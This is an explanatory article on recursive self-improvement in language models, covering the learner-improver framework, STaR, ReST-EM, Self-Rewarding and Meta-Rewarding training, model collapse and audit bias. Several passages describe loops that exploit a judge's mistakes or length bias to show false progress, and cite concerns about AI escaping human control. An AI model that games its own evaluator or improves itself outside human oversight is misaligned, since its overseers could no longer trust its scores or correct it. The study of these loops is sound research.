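# Recursive self-improvement in language-model agents: feeding evaluation results back into training, and how this differs from repeated fine-tuning

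## What makes self-improvement recursive

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps make a better version of itself, which then helps make the next one. For decades the phrase was used in speculation about machines that design machines, but it now appears mostly in reports of experiments. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, searched a preprint server for the phrase and its close variants and found 173 papers, 153 of them from 2026.

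Many of the systems in these papers are language-model agents that take tests and use the results to change themselves. Ordinary training looks similar from the outside, since developers also test a model, find its weaknesses, retrain it and release a better version. Repeating that cycle does not make it recursive, and researchers disagree about how much more the term requires.

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. It stores what it learned in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights. All training after this first stage is called post-training. The simplest kind is fine-tuning, in which developers continue the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes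 high-scoring behaviour more likely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps and checks the result of each action before choosing the next. Its harness is everything around the model that makes this possible, such as prompts, tools, memory and control code. The definitions of agent and harness roughly follow *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers.

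### From Good to seed AI

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need to make. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) is sceptical of that claim. Its author expects that, for the foreseeable future, major advances in AI that need new ideas will still come from humans.

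*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's argument as a claim about feedback in technological development, which can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware together. The argument does not require a single program that edits its own code. On this reading, the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, is a single program that edits its own code. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has found a formal proof that the change would be beneficial, according to Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence*. Because of the proof, the machine needs no trial run, and a bad change can't get through on a lucky score. However, hardly anybody can prove that an edit to a neural network's training will help. Later systems with a similar ambition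 run each candidate against executable tests, which are much easier to produce than proofs but can be wrong. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe this use of tests in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey about robots.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, used the term "seed AI" for a modest starting system built to understand and rewrite itself. Unlike Good's machine, which already surpasses people when the process begins, a seed AI could start well below human ability, so the argument depends entirely on whether each version is better than the last at making improvements.

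### One round of the loop

Surveys of robot learning have drawn some of the most careful lines here, and their notation carries over to language models without much trouble. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, separate two objects. The learner, *x*, is the model or agent whose capability a round should raise. The improver, *φ*, is whatever works out what is wrong with the learner and proposes a change: a person, a fixed script, another agent, or the learner itself in a second role. With their symbols and a few more, round *t* looks like this:

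- Eₜ = observe(xₜ)
- cₜ = φₜ(Eₜ)
- x′ₜ = train(xₜ, cₜ)
- xₜ₊₁ = x′ₜ if J(x′ₜ) > J(xₜ), and xₜ otherwise

E is the capability evidence, c is the change the improver chose, x′ is the candidate that training produces, and J is the judge's score.

Suppose the learner is a model that solves 40 of 100 programming problems. Observing it means running it on the problems and recording its score, its failed answers, and the transcripts of its attempts. The improver uses this record to diagnose the failures. Perhaps in half of them the model misread an error message and then repaired the wrong line. Several changes could follow from that diagnosis, such as adding training examples with error messages, rewarding the model for reading the full message before editing, or training for longer. The improver chooses one, say 2,000 worked examples, and training on them produces a candidate. The judge scores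 the candidate and the old learner on the same problems, and the next round starts from whichever did better.

In the last step, the loop uses a score, called its development signal, to decide which changes to keep. If that score is noisy, the loop will accept changes even when none of them helps. Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out a case in which no proposed change helps and the scores differ only by independent random errors. A loop that accepts each proposal that beats the current best will still accept an average of 2.9 out of 25 proposals, or 4.2 out of 99. The development score rises while true ability stays the same. They offer this as a reference point rather than a bound, because in a real loop all candidates face the same test problems, so their errors are correlated to some degree.

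Real cases can go wrong in less statistical ways. In a self-play study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, but the share of exactly correct answers, which was hidden from the loop, did not change. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task. A loop therefore needs an audit, which is an evaluation that played no part in the loop's choices. The audit needs more than fresh problems, because if its grader shares the judge's bias toward long or plausible answers, it will confirm the same false progress.

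So far only the learner has changed. Han and colleagues add a second equation, for the improver:

- φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Eₜ)

R is whatever revises the improver, φ. In ordinary training, R leaves the improver unchanged, so φₜ₊₁ = φₜ. The loop becomes recursive when the revised improver chooses the next change to the learner.

With language models, the two equations can become one. If the same weights are used to solve the programming problems and to read the transcripts afterwards, training the learner also changes the improver, even if nobody intended it. Training on two thousand examples about error messages might make the model better at diagnosing its own failures, but it might also make it see error-message problems that aren't there.

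### Five requirements

To improve itself recursively, a system needs evidence about its own capability. A transcript in which the model misreads an error message provides such evidence, while a new programming textbook is only training data that any model could use. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) defines RSI as a system reading its own failures and improving the machinery that builds models, so that every later model benefits.

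The system also has to read that evidence and choose the change, which most training pipelines don't do. If an engineer goes through the transcripts and decides what data to add, the engineer is the improver, even if everything else is automated. The engineer may well get better at the job with every release, but Luo and colleagues explicitly say that an outside designer's growing expertise does not make the system recursive. One can reply that the system is the whole laboratory, including the engineer, and that seems fair on Good's broad picture. But then anyone claiming recursion has to say what the system includes, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accordingly insists on stating how much humans are involved and where.

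For self-improvement to be recursive, the change must persist. A model can do better on a task by criticising its own draft, or by sampling fifty answers and picking one, but the gain ends with the task. Chen, Wang and Qu order improvements by how long they last: a refined answer lasts for one episode, a weight update during use lasts for a session, and changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely. Commercial products often store signals from use and train on them later. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish this from self-improvement during deployment, because the running system doesn't improve until a separate training job delivers a new version. That new version does persist, so this approach still meets the requirement.

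The changed system must also take part in the next round of improvement, and merely being trained again does not count. It could write the data, diagnose the failures, pick the change or judge the candidates. A robotics experiment shows how easily a loop can fail to meet this condition. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a strong general model write a program for a manipulation task, run it in simulation, read what went wrong and write the next version. The program changed from round to round, but the model's weights, prompts, tools and way of diagnosing failures stayed fixed. The researchers acknowledge that the recursion applies to the program and not to the model that writes it.

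In 8 of 8 controlled campaigns, a session that inherited the previous program and its test evidence produced a better program than a rewrite from scratch. Most of that advantage remained when the model inherited the program without the formal test feedback. The feedback added only a little, and although the effect was in the same direction in 3 of 3 campaigns, that is too few to be conclusive. A loop that uses its own test results can therefore still get most of its improvement from something simpler, such as not starting over.

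Finally, the changed system must do its part better than its predecessor. A system allowed to rewrite its own improver may make it worse or change it without any effect. Good's argument depends entirely on this requirement, which is also the hardest to test.

Three familiar kinds of training meet some of these requirements. Iterated fine-tuning trains a model repeatedly on new data without changing the training procedure. Self-training does the same, but the model generates the data and a filter or judge selects which examples to keep. A data flywheel trains a product's next version on records of how people used the current one.

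| Requirement | Iterated fine-tuning | Self-training | Data flywheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about its own capability | Sometimes, often just a score | Yes, the filter's verdicts on its answers | Yes, records of use |
| The system reads it and chooses the change | No, people or a script do | No, a fixed rule picks examples | Usually no, engineers or a fixed pipeline do |
| The update persists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
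| The changed system takes part in the next round | No, it only receives training | Yes, it writes the data | In a thin sense, its use yields the next records |
| It does its part better | No, the procedure stays the same | Possible, needs a test | Possible, needs a test |

Self-training is a borderline case. Luo and colleagues describe the classic version, Noisy Student, in which a teacher model labels unlabelled data, a student trains on the result, and the student becomes the next teacher. A better student writes better labels, so a change in one round affects the next. But the recipe for generating, filtering and training stays fixed. Even when a model also judges its own answers, so that the evaluator changes with training, the judging prompt and the recipe stay the same. Self-training is therefore weakly recursive if writing the data counts as part of the improver's job, but not recursive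 if the improver is whoever decides on the recipe. The second definition is more useful for telling systems apart, since almost any model that trains on its own output would qualify under the first.

Reinforcement learning is not recursive either, because it improves behaviour under an objective and an update rule that somebody chose beforehand. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot that lets objects slip. Tuning its grip under a fixed penalty for slipping improves the robot, while a search that revises the penalty changes how the robot learns. Repeating the tuning never revises the penalty. Meta-learning, which trains over many tasks so that new ones take less training, comes closer because it changes the learning procedure itself, for instance when the system learns its own update rule. However, the outer process that produced the rule still comes from the system's designers and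 does not change.

For Luo and colleagues, self-improvement is recursive when the component that produces revisions changes with the history of past revisions. They do not require everything to change, so a system can meet this criterion even though something above each improver stays fixed. An improver that learns from its own record of repairs can qualify even if a fixed recipe trains it. An improver whose code is replaced every round does not qualify if the new code comes from a designer or from a search that does not learn as it proceeds.

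### A better learner or a better improver

Han and colleagues distinguish three claims that are easily confused when the only evidence is a rising score. Capability gain means that the learner performs better than before. Mechanistic recursion means that the system has changed how it produces updates and keeps using the changed process. Improver gain means that the changed process produces better learning afterwards. A robot that grasps more objects after training shows capability gain. If it also detects that its data contain too few slips, changes how it samples, and keeps the new sampling rule for later training, that is mechanistic recursion. Only later learning from matched starting points can show whether the new rule also produces improver gain.

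Chen, Zhu and Zheng draw slightly different distinctions. A product claim concerns the final system. Process claims concern the loop: that gains accumulate over rounds, that they recur when someone reruns the loop from the start, that a later improver beats an earlier one, and that these improver gains grow over time. They treat the better improver as the distinctively recursive claim. A loop whose improver never changes can still deliver a better product, steady accumulation and repeatable results, and many useful systems are of this kind. The later claims also do not always depend on the earlier ones. A later improver could be better than an earlier one even in a run whose scores stayed flat because the learner could not improve further.

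Luo and colleagues set the strictest requirements for recursion, which they split into two links. The first holds if what the improver retained from earlier repairs makes it better at handling new failures. Learners trained by procedures it devises with its knowledge after those repairs must do better than matched learners trained by procedures it devises with only its knowledge from before them. The second link holds if the improved improver can use what it learned to improve itself again. Its revised version must beat both the improver it started from and a revision proposed without the newly acquired knowledge. In 2026, they found no robot study that had isolated this kind of gain.

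A hypothetical example shows why a score curve cannot establish whether self-improvement is recursive. A learner scores 40 out of 100, and its improver closes 20% of the remaining gap in every round, so the first round adds 12 of the missing 60 points. An identical learner has an improver that itself improves, closing 20% of the remaining gap in the first round, 25% in the second and 30% in the third.

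| Round | Fixed improver closes | Score | Improving one closes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 40 | | 40 |
| 1 | 20% | 52 | 20% | 52 |
| 2 | 20% | 61.6 | 25% | 64 |
| 3 | 20% | 69.3 | 30% | 74.8 |

Both curves rise, but only the right-hand one contains any improver gain, and the shape of the curves is not enough to tell them apart. The fixed improver adds 12, 9.6 and 7.7 points. The improving one adds 12, 12 and 10.8, so its gains also shrink by the third round, because less remains to fix. A different fixed improver that added 12 points every round would reach 52, 64 and 76, finishing ahead of the improving one.

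Chen, Zhu and Zheng explain why gains within a single run cannot show whether the improver has got better. The learner and the improver change together, so each improver is tested only on the learner from its own round. Later gains may be smaller because the learner is near its ceiling, or larger because an unchanged improver has reached problems that are easier to fix. Recording more rounds of the same run does not solve this. A swap test would, because it starts the earlier and later improvers from the same learner. In this example, both would start from a learner that scores 40 points, and they would raise it to 52 and 58 respectively.

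### The dispute over the word

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a coding assistant in a laboratory to a system that needs no laboratory staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that the leading companies also define it differently, with some counting any feedback from AI into model improvement and others meaning an AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously.

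On the loosest reading, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people already use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* likewise describes a feedback loop wherever AI-written code enters the systems that train future models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also starts with a broad definition, in which AI facilitates its own research and development and so leads to systems that can facilitate it further. According to a footnote in that paper, "self" has no philosophical meaning here, and "recursive auto-improvement" would do as well.

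The loose reading has some merit because it matches Good's picture of feedback running through a whole research effort and does not depend on a dramatic moment that may never come. But a model that writes training code faster may leave the choice of what to train unchanged. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also argues that more AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. Taken far enough, this definition would include any tool that helps build the next tool, such as a compiler.

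Others emphasize autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says no such system exists yet. Yang, cited in Der Spiegel (2026), does not apply the term to current practice because humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve (the improver's job in the loop above) and the AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results (the judge's job). Full autonomy is different from improver gain, however, since a system could build one successor without any help and then another by exactly the same method. The popular account in the Hindustan Times, *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, therefore adds the condition that the improvements grow with each iteration.

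Han and colleagues and Luo and colleagues call self-improvement recursive only if the improver itself changes. The research literature generally uses the term more loosely. In the census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 90 studies described their own loop or system as recursive self-improvement, and 26 claimed a better improvement procedure. Bai and colleagues apply the term to a loop that keeps refining a persistent program using that program's own test runs, although the program's author never changes. They define their usage clearly, but the term now covers systems whose improver changes and systems whose improver stays fixed, and Good's argument depends on the improver changing.

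Chen, Wang and Qu use an even stricter definition. They distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. By this standard, nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind. The distinction matters because a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" can drift in ways that a system with a fixed evaluator cannot. But the definition oddly excludes a system that gets better each year at raising scores on one trustworthy, unchanging test, which is close to what Good had in mind. Also, once the criteria change, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale, so progress is hardest to establish for the systems that do qualify.

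Some researchers rate recursive self-improvement on a scale instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. The best-known scale has five levels and comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint by Duan and colleagues dated 10 September 2026. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, humans lead the development at the lower levels, while at higher levels the system identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to address them. Bai and colleagues place their own loop at the first three levels, which they describe as executing improvements, choosing the strategy and acquiring the experience to learn from. At Level 5, the system improves the improvement process itself.

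Outside researchers had mixed reactions to the paper. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford told Live Science that it describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious "last" model that humans built. Peter Bentley of University College London pointed out that evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have used feedback to refine systems for decades. He argued that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its training and its hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. His historical point seems right, and it is a good reason not to call every feedback loop recursive. His hardware requirement is harder to accept as part of the definition, because a system stuck with the same chips could still get better at using them to improve itself, though it would probably hit a limit sooner.

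Robotics has its own scales. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), by Zhou and colleagues, uses levels from L0 to L5. Luo and colleagues summarise it as ranking systems by whether an update changes capabilities or the improvement procedure and whether the gain holds on other tasks, with the top level requiring independent verification of a recursive gain. Han and colleagues use four levels of evidence: adaptation that disappears when the task resets (L0), a capability gain that lasts (L1), a revision of the improvement process that later rounds inherit (L2), and a verified improver gain (L3).

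A level on one of these scales does not correspond to a level on another. Duan and colleagues grade how much of the work the system does for itself, whereas Han and colleagues grade what an experiment has established and record human involvement separately. A fully automatic pipeline with a frozen improver could run for months and never get past L1. A slower system could reach L3 if the component proposing changes learns from each round, even if people approve every change.

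## STaR and Self-Rewarding Language Models: retraining on a model's own answers

The basic self-training loop for language models dates from 2022. Since then, researchers have mostly changed how they choose which answers to keep. At first they checked answers against an answer key. Later they had the model grade its own answers, and then they also trained it to grade.

### STaR: keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

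A language model often does better on a hard question if it writes out its reasoning first. Training it to do so takes examples of reasoning, which people have to write by hand, whereas questions with only a final answer are plentiful. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used a few handwritten examples and a large set of questions with answers to make the missing reasoning. They believed that this was the first technique to let a pretrained language model improve itself repeatedly with its own language ability. The name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner, and one round works like this:

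1. The prompt shows the model about ten questions with worked reasoning and then a new question. The model writes its own reasoning and an answer.
2. A script compares the answer with the answer key and keeps the reasoning if they match.
3. If they don't match, the prompt reveals the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. The script keeps this reasoning if it ends at the right answer, but removes the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
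4. Fine-tuning on all the retained reasoning produces a new model.
5. The new model attempts the questions again.

One question in STaR asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. If the model picks "fruit market", STaR prompts it again with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The model then only has to explain why that answer is right, which is easier than finding it. Without these hints, the loop eventually stalls because the model never trains on the questions it can't solve.

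The fine-tuning in step 4 always starts from the original model to avoid overfitting (learning the training questions too closely to do well on others). STaR therefore discards the weights from each round after using them to generate the reasoning for the next, so any improvement carries over only through that text.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

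| Accuracy | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on final answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. On adding two whole numbers of up to five digits, it reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, against 76.3% for training without written steps. Early in training on addition, a single round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model had to get good at each length before it made progress on the next.

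The CommonsenseQA figures are probably slightly too high, because Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until performance stopped rising and reported the best result on 1,221 development questions. A score on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so picking the best of many rounds could add two or three points by luck. Most of the 12.5-point lead over answer-only training would remain after correcting for this, but the 3.7-point gain credited to hints is less certain.

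A bigger weakness is that the script checks only the answer, not the reasoning. On a question with five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Suppose the model can work out 40 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 60. The script will keep about 12 lucky guesses, so about 12 of the 52 retained examples, or 23%, will contain reasoning that didn't produce the right answer. With yes-or-no questions, it would be 30 out of 70, or 43%. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they found some correct answers whose reasoning merely asserted that the chosen option had the property in the question. Still, the average quality of the reasoning seems to have improved. When 20 crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after STaR, they were 30% more likely to rank the later ones higher.

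The loop also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't improve even on addition because it produced too little correct reasoning to learn from.

### ReST-EM: the same loop as expectation-maximisation

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a similar loop on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. Their version, ReST-EM, replaces the hints with repeated sampling. It generates 32 solutions for each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 for each problem in APPS, a set of programming tasks. It then checks each solution against an answer key or test cases and keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem for training, so that easy problems don't crowd out hard ones. As in STaR, every round fine-tunes the original model.

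The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard method in statistics for fitting a model when some of the relevant information is hidden. Here the hidden part is which solution to write. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model writes solution y to problem x, and let r(x, y) be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The method alternates between two steps:

- Expectation: q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p(y | x)
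- Maximisation: choose new weights that maximise the average of log p(y | x) over solutions drawn from q

The first step builds a target distribution, q, by deleting the wrong solutions and rescaling the rest. The second trains the model to imitate that target. Both steps raise, or at least never lower, the same quantity:

L = E_q[log P(success | x, y)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is high if q favours solutions that succeed. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from what the model would write. The expectation step finds the best q for the current model, and the maximisation step then moves the model towards q. L is a lower bound on the log-probability of success, up to a constant, so raising it is a reasonable way to seek more correct answers. STaR has a similar justification, since it approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer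 and 0 otherwise.

The equations also give a reason to expect gains to level off. Suppose the model writes one correct solution to a problem 20% of the time, a different correct one 10% of the time, and wrong ones otherwise. The expectation step gives the two correct solutions probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If the model matched those probabilities exactly after one round of training, it would always solve this problem, and a second round would change nothing.

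Real rounds differ because the samples are limited and because training on some problems helps with others. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 72% chance that all 32 attempts will fail, in which case the problem adds nothing to the training data. If training on other problems in the first round raises that success rate to 10%, the second round will almost certainly produce a correct solution. Later rounds are useful as long as they keep adding problems that earlier rounds failed to solve.

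This roughly fits what Singh and colleagues found. On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round, and later rounds added little. The largest model reached 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, so repeating the loop beat sampling more by only 1.6 points. They didn't repeat these runs, because of the cost, so part of that gap could be variation between runs. They suggested such variation as a possible reason why, in another experiment, training on 4,000 problems did slightly worse than training on 2,000.

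On APPS, accuracy on new problems fell in the second round, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily on both APPS and MATH. A loop that used only training accuracy to decide when to stop would have continued. Because of this gap, Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting. APPS has 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH, so it supports fewer rounds of retraining.

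Over the whole run, the gains were about 6 points on each benchmark and slightly larger for the biggest model. Training on the model's solutions also beat training on human-written ones when each set had one solution for each of about 5,000 MATH problems. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write.

However, a smaller PaLM 2 model improved more when trained on the larger model's solutions than on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. Much of the apparent self-improvement here comes from having many verified solutions, regardless of which model generated them.

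The two studies reached opposite conclusions about how to get more of those solutions. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling with more randomness produced too many correct answers with bad reasoning, so they preferred hints. In preliminary tests, Singh and colleagues found the same problem with hints and chose random sampling instead. The models differed greatly in size and ability, which may explain the difference. Checking answers against a key doesn't detect bad reasoning, so in both studies people had to notice the problem and choose the method.

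### Self-Rewarding: the model grades its own answers

Mathematics can be graded with answer keys and code with test cases, but neither method can show which of two letters of complaint is better. The usual solution has been to train a separate reward model on human preferences, then freeze it while the language model trains against it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the separate model and had the language model grade its own answers, so that training can improve both its answers and its grading.

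Yuan and colleagues began with Meta's Llama 2 70B and two sets of data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written and ranked by people. One set had 3,200 instructions with good human answers. The other had 1,630 examples of grading, each with a short justification and a score out of five. A model wrote these justifications and scores, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. Training on both sets produced the first model, M1.

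From there, each round has four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions in the style of the human ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each instruction.
3. The same model grades each answer three times out of five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the scores are averaged.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless they tie, and the current model trains on the pairs.

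The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Including both answers matters, because adding only the good ones, much as STaR does, did not help when Yuan and colleagues tried it.

M1 graded the 3,964 pairs that trained M2, and M2 graded the 6,942 pairs that trained M3. Each new model starts from the previous model's weights, so it inherits the ability to both answer and grade.

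| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings, pair by pair | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use GPT-4 to judge a model's answers to general requests. Scores on both rose steadily, and M3 beat M2 in 47.7% of direct comparisons and lost 12.5%. The researchers themselves also compared answers to 50 instructions, without knowing which model had written them, and their preferences followed the same order. But the models hardly improved at mathematics and logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues take to suggest that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

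The third row of the table is the one relevant to recursion, because it suggests that the judge improved without new human grading data. Yuan and colleagues think this happened because grading is a kind of instruction, and the model was getting better at following instructions. The judge improved by only 3 points over two rounds of self-training, whereas the original grading examples, which relied on human rankings, had raised the same figure from 65.1% to 78.7%. The held-out test also probably covers only about 190 instructions, so chance could account for some of the 3-point gain.

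M3's answers were also 2.3 times as long as M1's. Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so GPT-4 may have favored M3 partly for the length of its answers. M2 may also have favored longer answers when it graded the training pairs.

### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge as well

Self-Rewarding doesn't train the judge directly. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that this would make progress level off quickly or lead the model to exploit the judge's mistakes. They added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares two of its own gradings of one answer and picks the more accurate one.

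For each instruction, the model writes seven answers and grades each one 11 times. The loop then selects the answer whose scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge compares the gradings of that answer in pairs, in both orders to correct for any bias toward the one shown first. Each grading gets a rating from these comparisons, as chess players do from wins and losses. The best and worst gradings form a preference pair, and the model trains on these pairs as well as on pairs of answers.

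To control length, Wu and colleagues changed how the loop picks answers. Among those with nearly the top score, it prefers the shortest, and among those with nearly the bottom score, it rejects the longest. They gave the Self-Rewarding loop the same correction and ran both from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after adjusting for length:

| Round | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding | Difference |
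|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 4.0 |

As Wu and colleagues had predicted, Self-Rewarding levelled off in the last round while Meta-Rewarding kept improving. Longer answers can't explain the whole gain, because answers stayed about as long as they were at the start. But most of the difference between the two methods appears in the fourth round, after the loop had stopped training the judge. Only the first two rounds used pairs of gradings. The better judge may have had a delayed effect, but one run of each method is not enough to show that. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also point out that Wu and colleagues compared settings for the length correction on the same benchmark they report, so the final score is not fully independent of those choices.

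Later work found other limits. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models (2025)* reports that existing methods do poorly on mathematics, and has the judge score individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey from January 2026, notes that most self-rewarding systems still improve the model's answers but not its ability to judge them.

### Why self-rewarding is a borderline case

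Self-Rewarding comes closer than STaR to meeting the requirements for recursion set out above. STaR checks answers against a key that never changes, whereas Self-Rewarding uses the model's own grades to select answers, and training changes how the model grades. If M2 grades better than M1, M3 trains on better pairs.

However, people fixed every part of the procedure except that judgment. They decided that the model would write four answers, that the best and worst would form a pair, and that DPO would use the pairs to update the weights. They also chose which model would write the instructions, and used Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, to decide when to stop each training run. The model grades the answers it is given, and a script runs the remaining steps. Weak results in mathematics do not lead the model to request more mathematics problems.

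Some of these fixed choices had more effect than the self-training. The starting model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time with the grading prompt Yuan and colleagues used, but only 26.6% of the time with one that described the five points as levels of quality instead of separate criteria. That is a difference of 38.5 percentage points, while two rounds of self-training added 3. A system that could test and rewrite its own grading prompt would control a much more powerful part of the process. Meta-Rewarding trains the judge directly, but people write the grading criteria and the meta-judge's instructions, and training doesn't change them. SEAL, a later system, learns to write its own training data.

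A swap test could show whether the judge's improvement matters. M1 and M3 would grade the same answers from one model, two copies of that model would each train on one judge's pairs, and an independent evaluation would compare the copies. Chen, Zhu and Zheng checked 20 established works on self-improvement, including STaR and Meta-Rewarding. They found only one that compared improvers in this way, and it was neither of those two. They count the comparison between Meta-Rewarding and Self-Rewarding as related evidence because it compares two methods.

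### Loss of diversity

Training a model on its own output can gradually make its answers less varied, a problem known as model collapse. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite several studies on how recursively generated data or self-play can narrow a model's range of outputs or make the model worse. The best known is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

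Sampling alone is enough to cause it. For example, a model might solve a certain kind of problem by algebra half the time and by drawing a diagram the other half. If it writes 100 solutions, 54 might use algebra and 46 might use diagrams, just by chance. A model that learns to match those proportions exactly will use algebra 54% of the time, and nothing in later rounds pulls that share back towards 50%. If a method is missing from a sample altogether, the next model doesn't learn to use it, so it won't appear in later samples either.

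One way to measure variety is the chance that two solutions use different methods, which starts at 50%. With n solutions per round, each round multiplies this chance by 1 − 1/n on average. For n = 100, it loses 1% of its value per round and halves after 69 rounds. Rare methods can disappear much sooner. If the model uses a method 1% of the time, a sample of 100 solutions will miss it completely with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

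In this simple case, mixing in a little human data each round is enough to keep the solutions varied. Suppose each of the 100 examples has a 10% chance of coming from the original human data, where the methods are still evenly split. Sampling errors continue, but the human data pulls the model back towards an even split, and the chance that two solutions differ settles at about 47.5% instead of falling towards zero. Real models also make systematic errors, which a 10% share might not correct.

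A correctness check helps in a different way, by stopping wrong answers from accumulating, but it does not bring back correct methods that the model has stopped using. STaR and ReST-EM also have some protection against losing those methods, because every round starts from the original model and uses the original questions. STaR's handwritten examples also seem to limit drift. When Zelikman and colleagues left them out of the prompts in later rounds, the model's reasoning moved further from the original style, though they note that this might also free the model from the limits of those examples.

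Singh and colleagues tested for lost variety by giving the model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that has narrowed to a few methods might do better on its first attempt but worse over many. The ReST-EM model did better than the original at every number of attempts they tried, although its lead was usually largest with a single attempt. The smaller lead over many attempts could mean that the model had narrowed somewhat, or just that both models were running out of problems they could solve. Either way, up to three rounds of training on verified solutions did not cause a collapse.

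Self-Rewarding has no answer key, and its results are more mixed. Between M1 and M3, accuracy fell by 4.4 points on a set of science questions, by 3.6 on factual questions and by 2.6 on GSM8K, while a broad knowledge test stayed level. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as mostly maintained and suggest that it fell because the training instructions had little to do with these tasks. That may well be the reason, but anyone running the loop for 30 rounds instead of two would need to watch such declines closely.

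### When the audit shares the judge's errors

A judge with a consistent bias will push the model toward that bias, and an audit that shares the bias will not reveal it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng worked out how much the shared bias distorts the audit's result.

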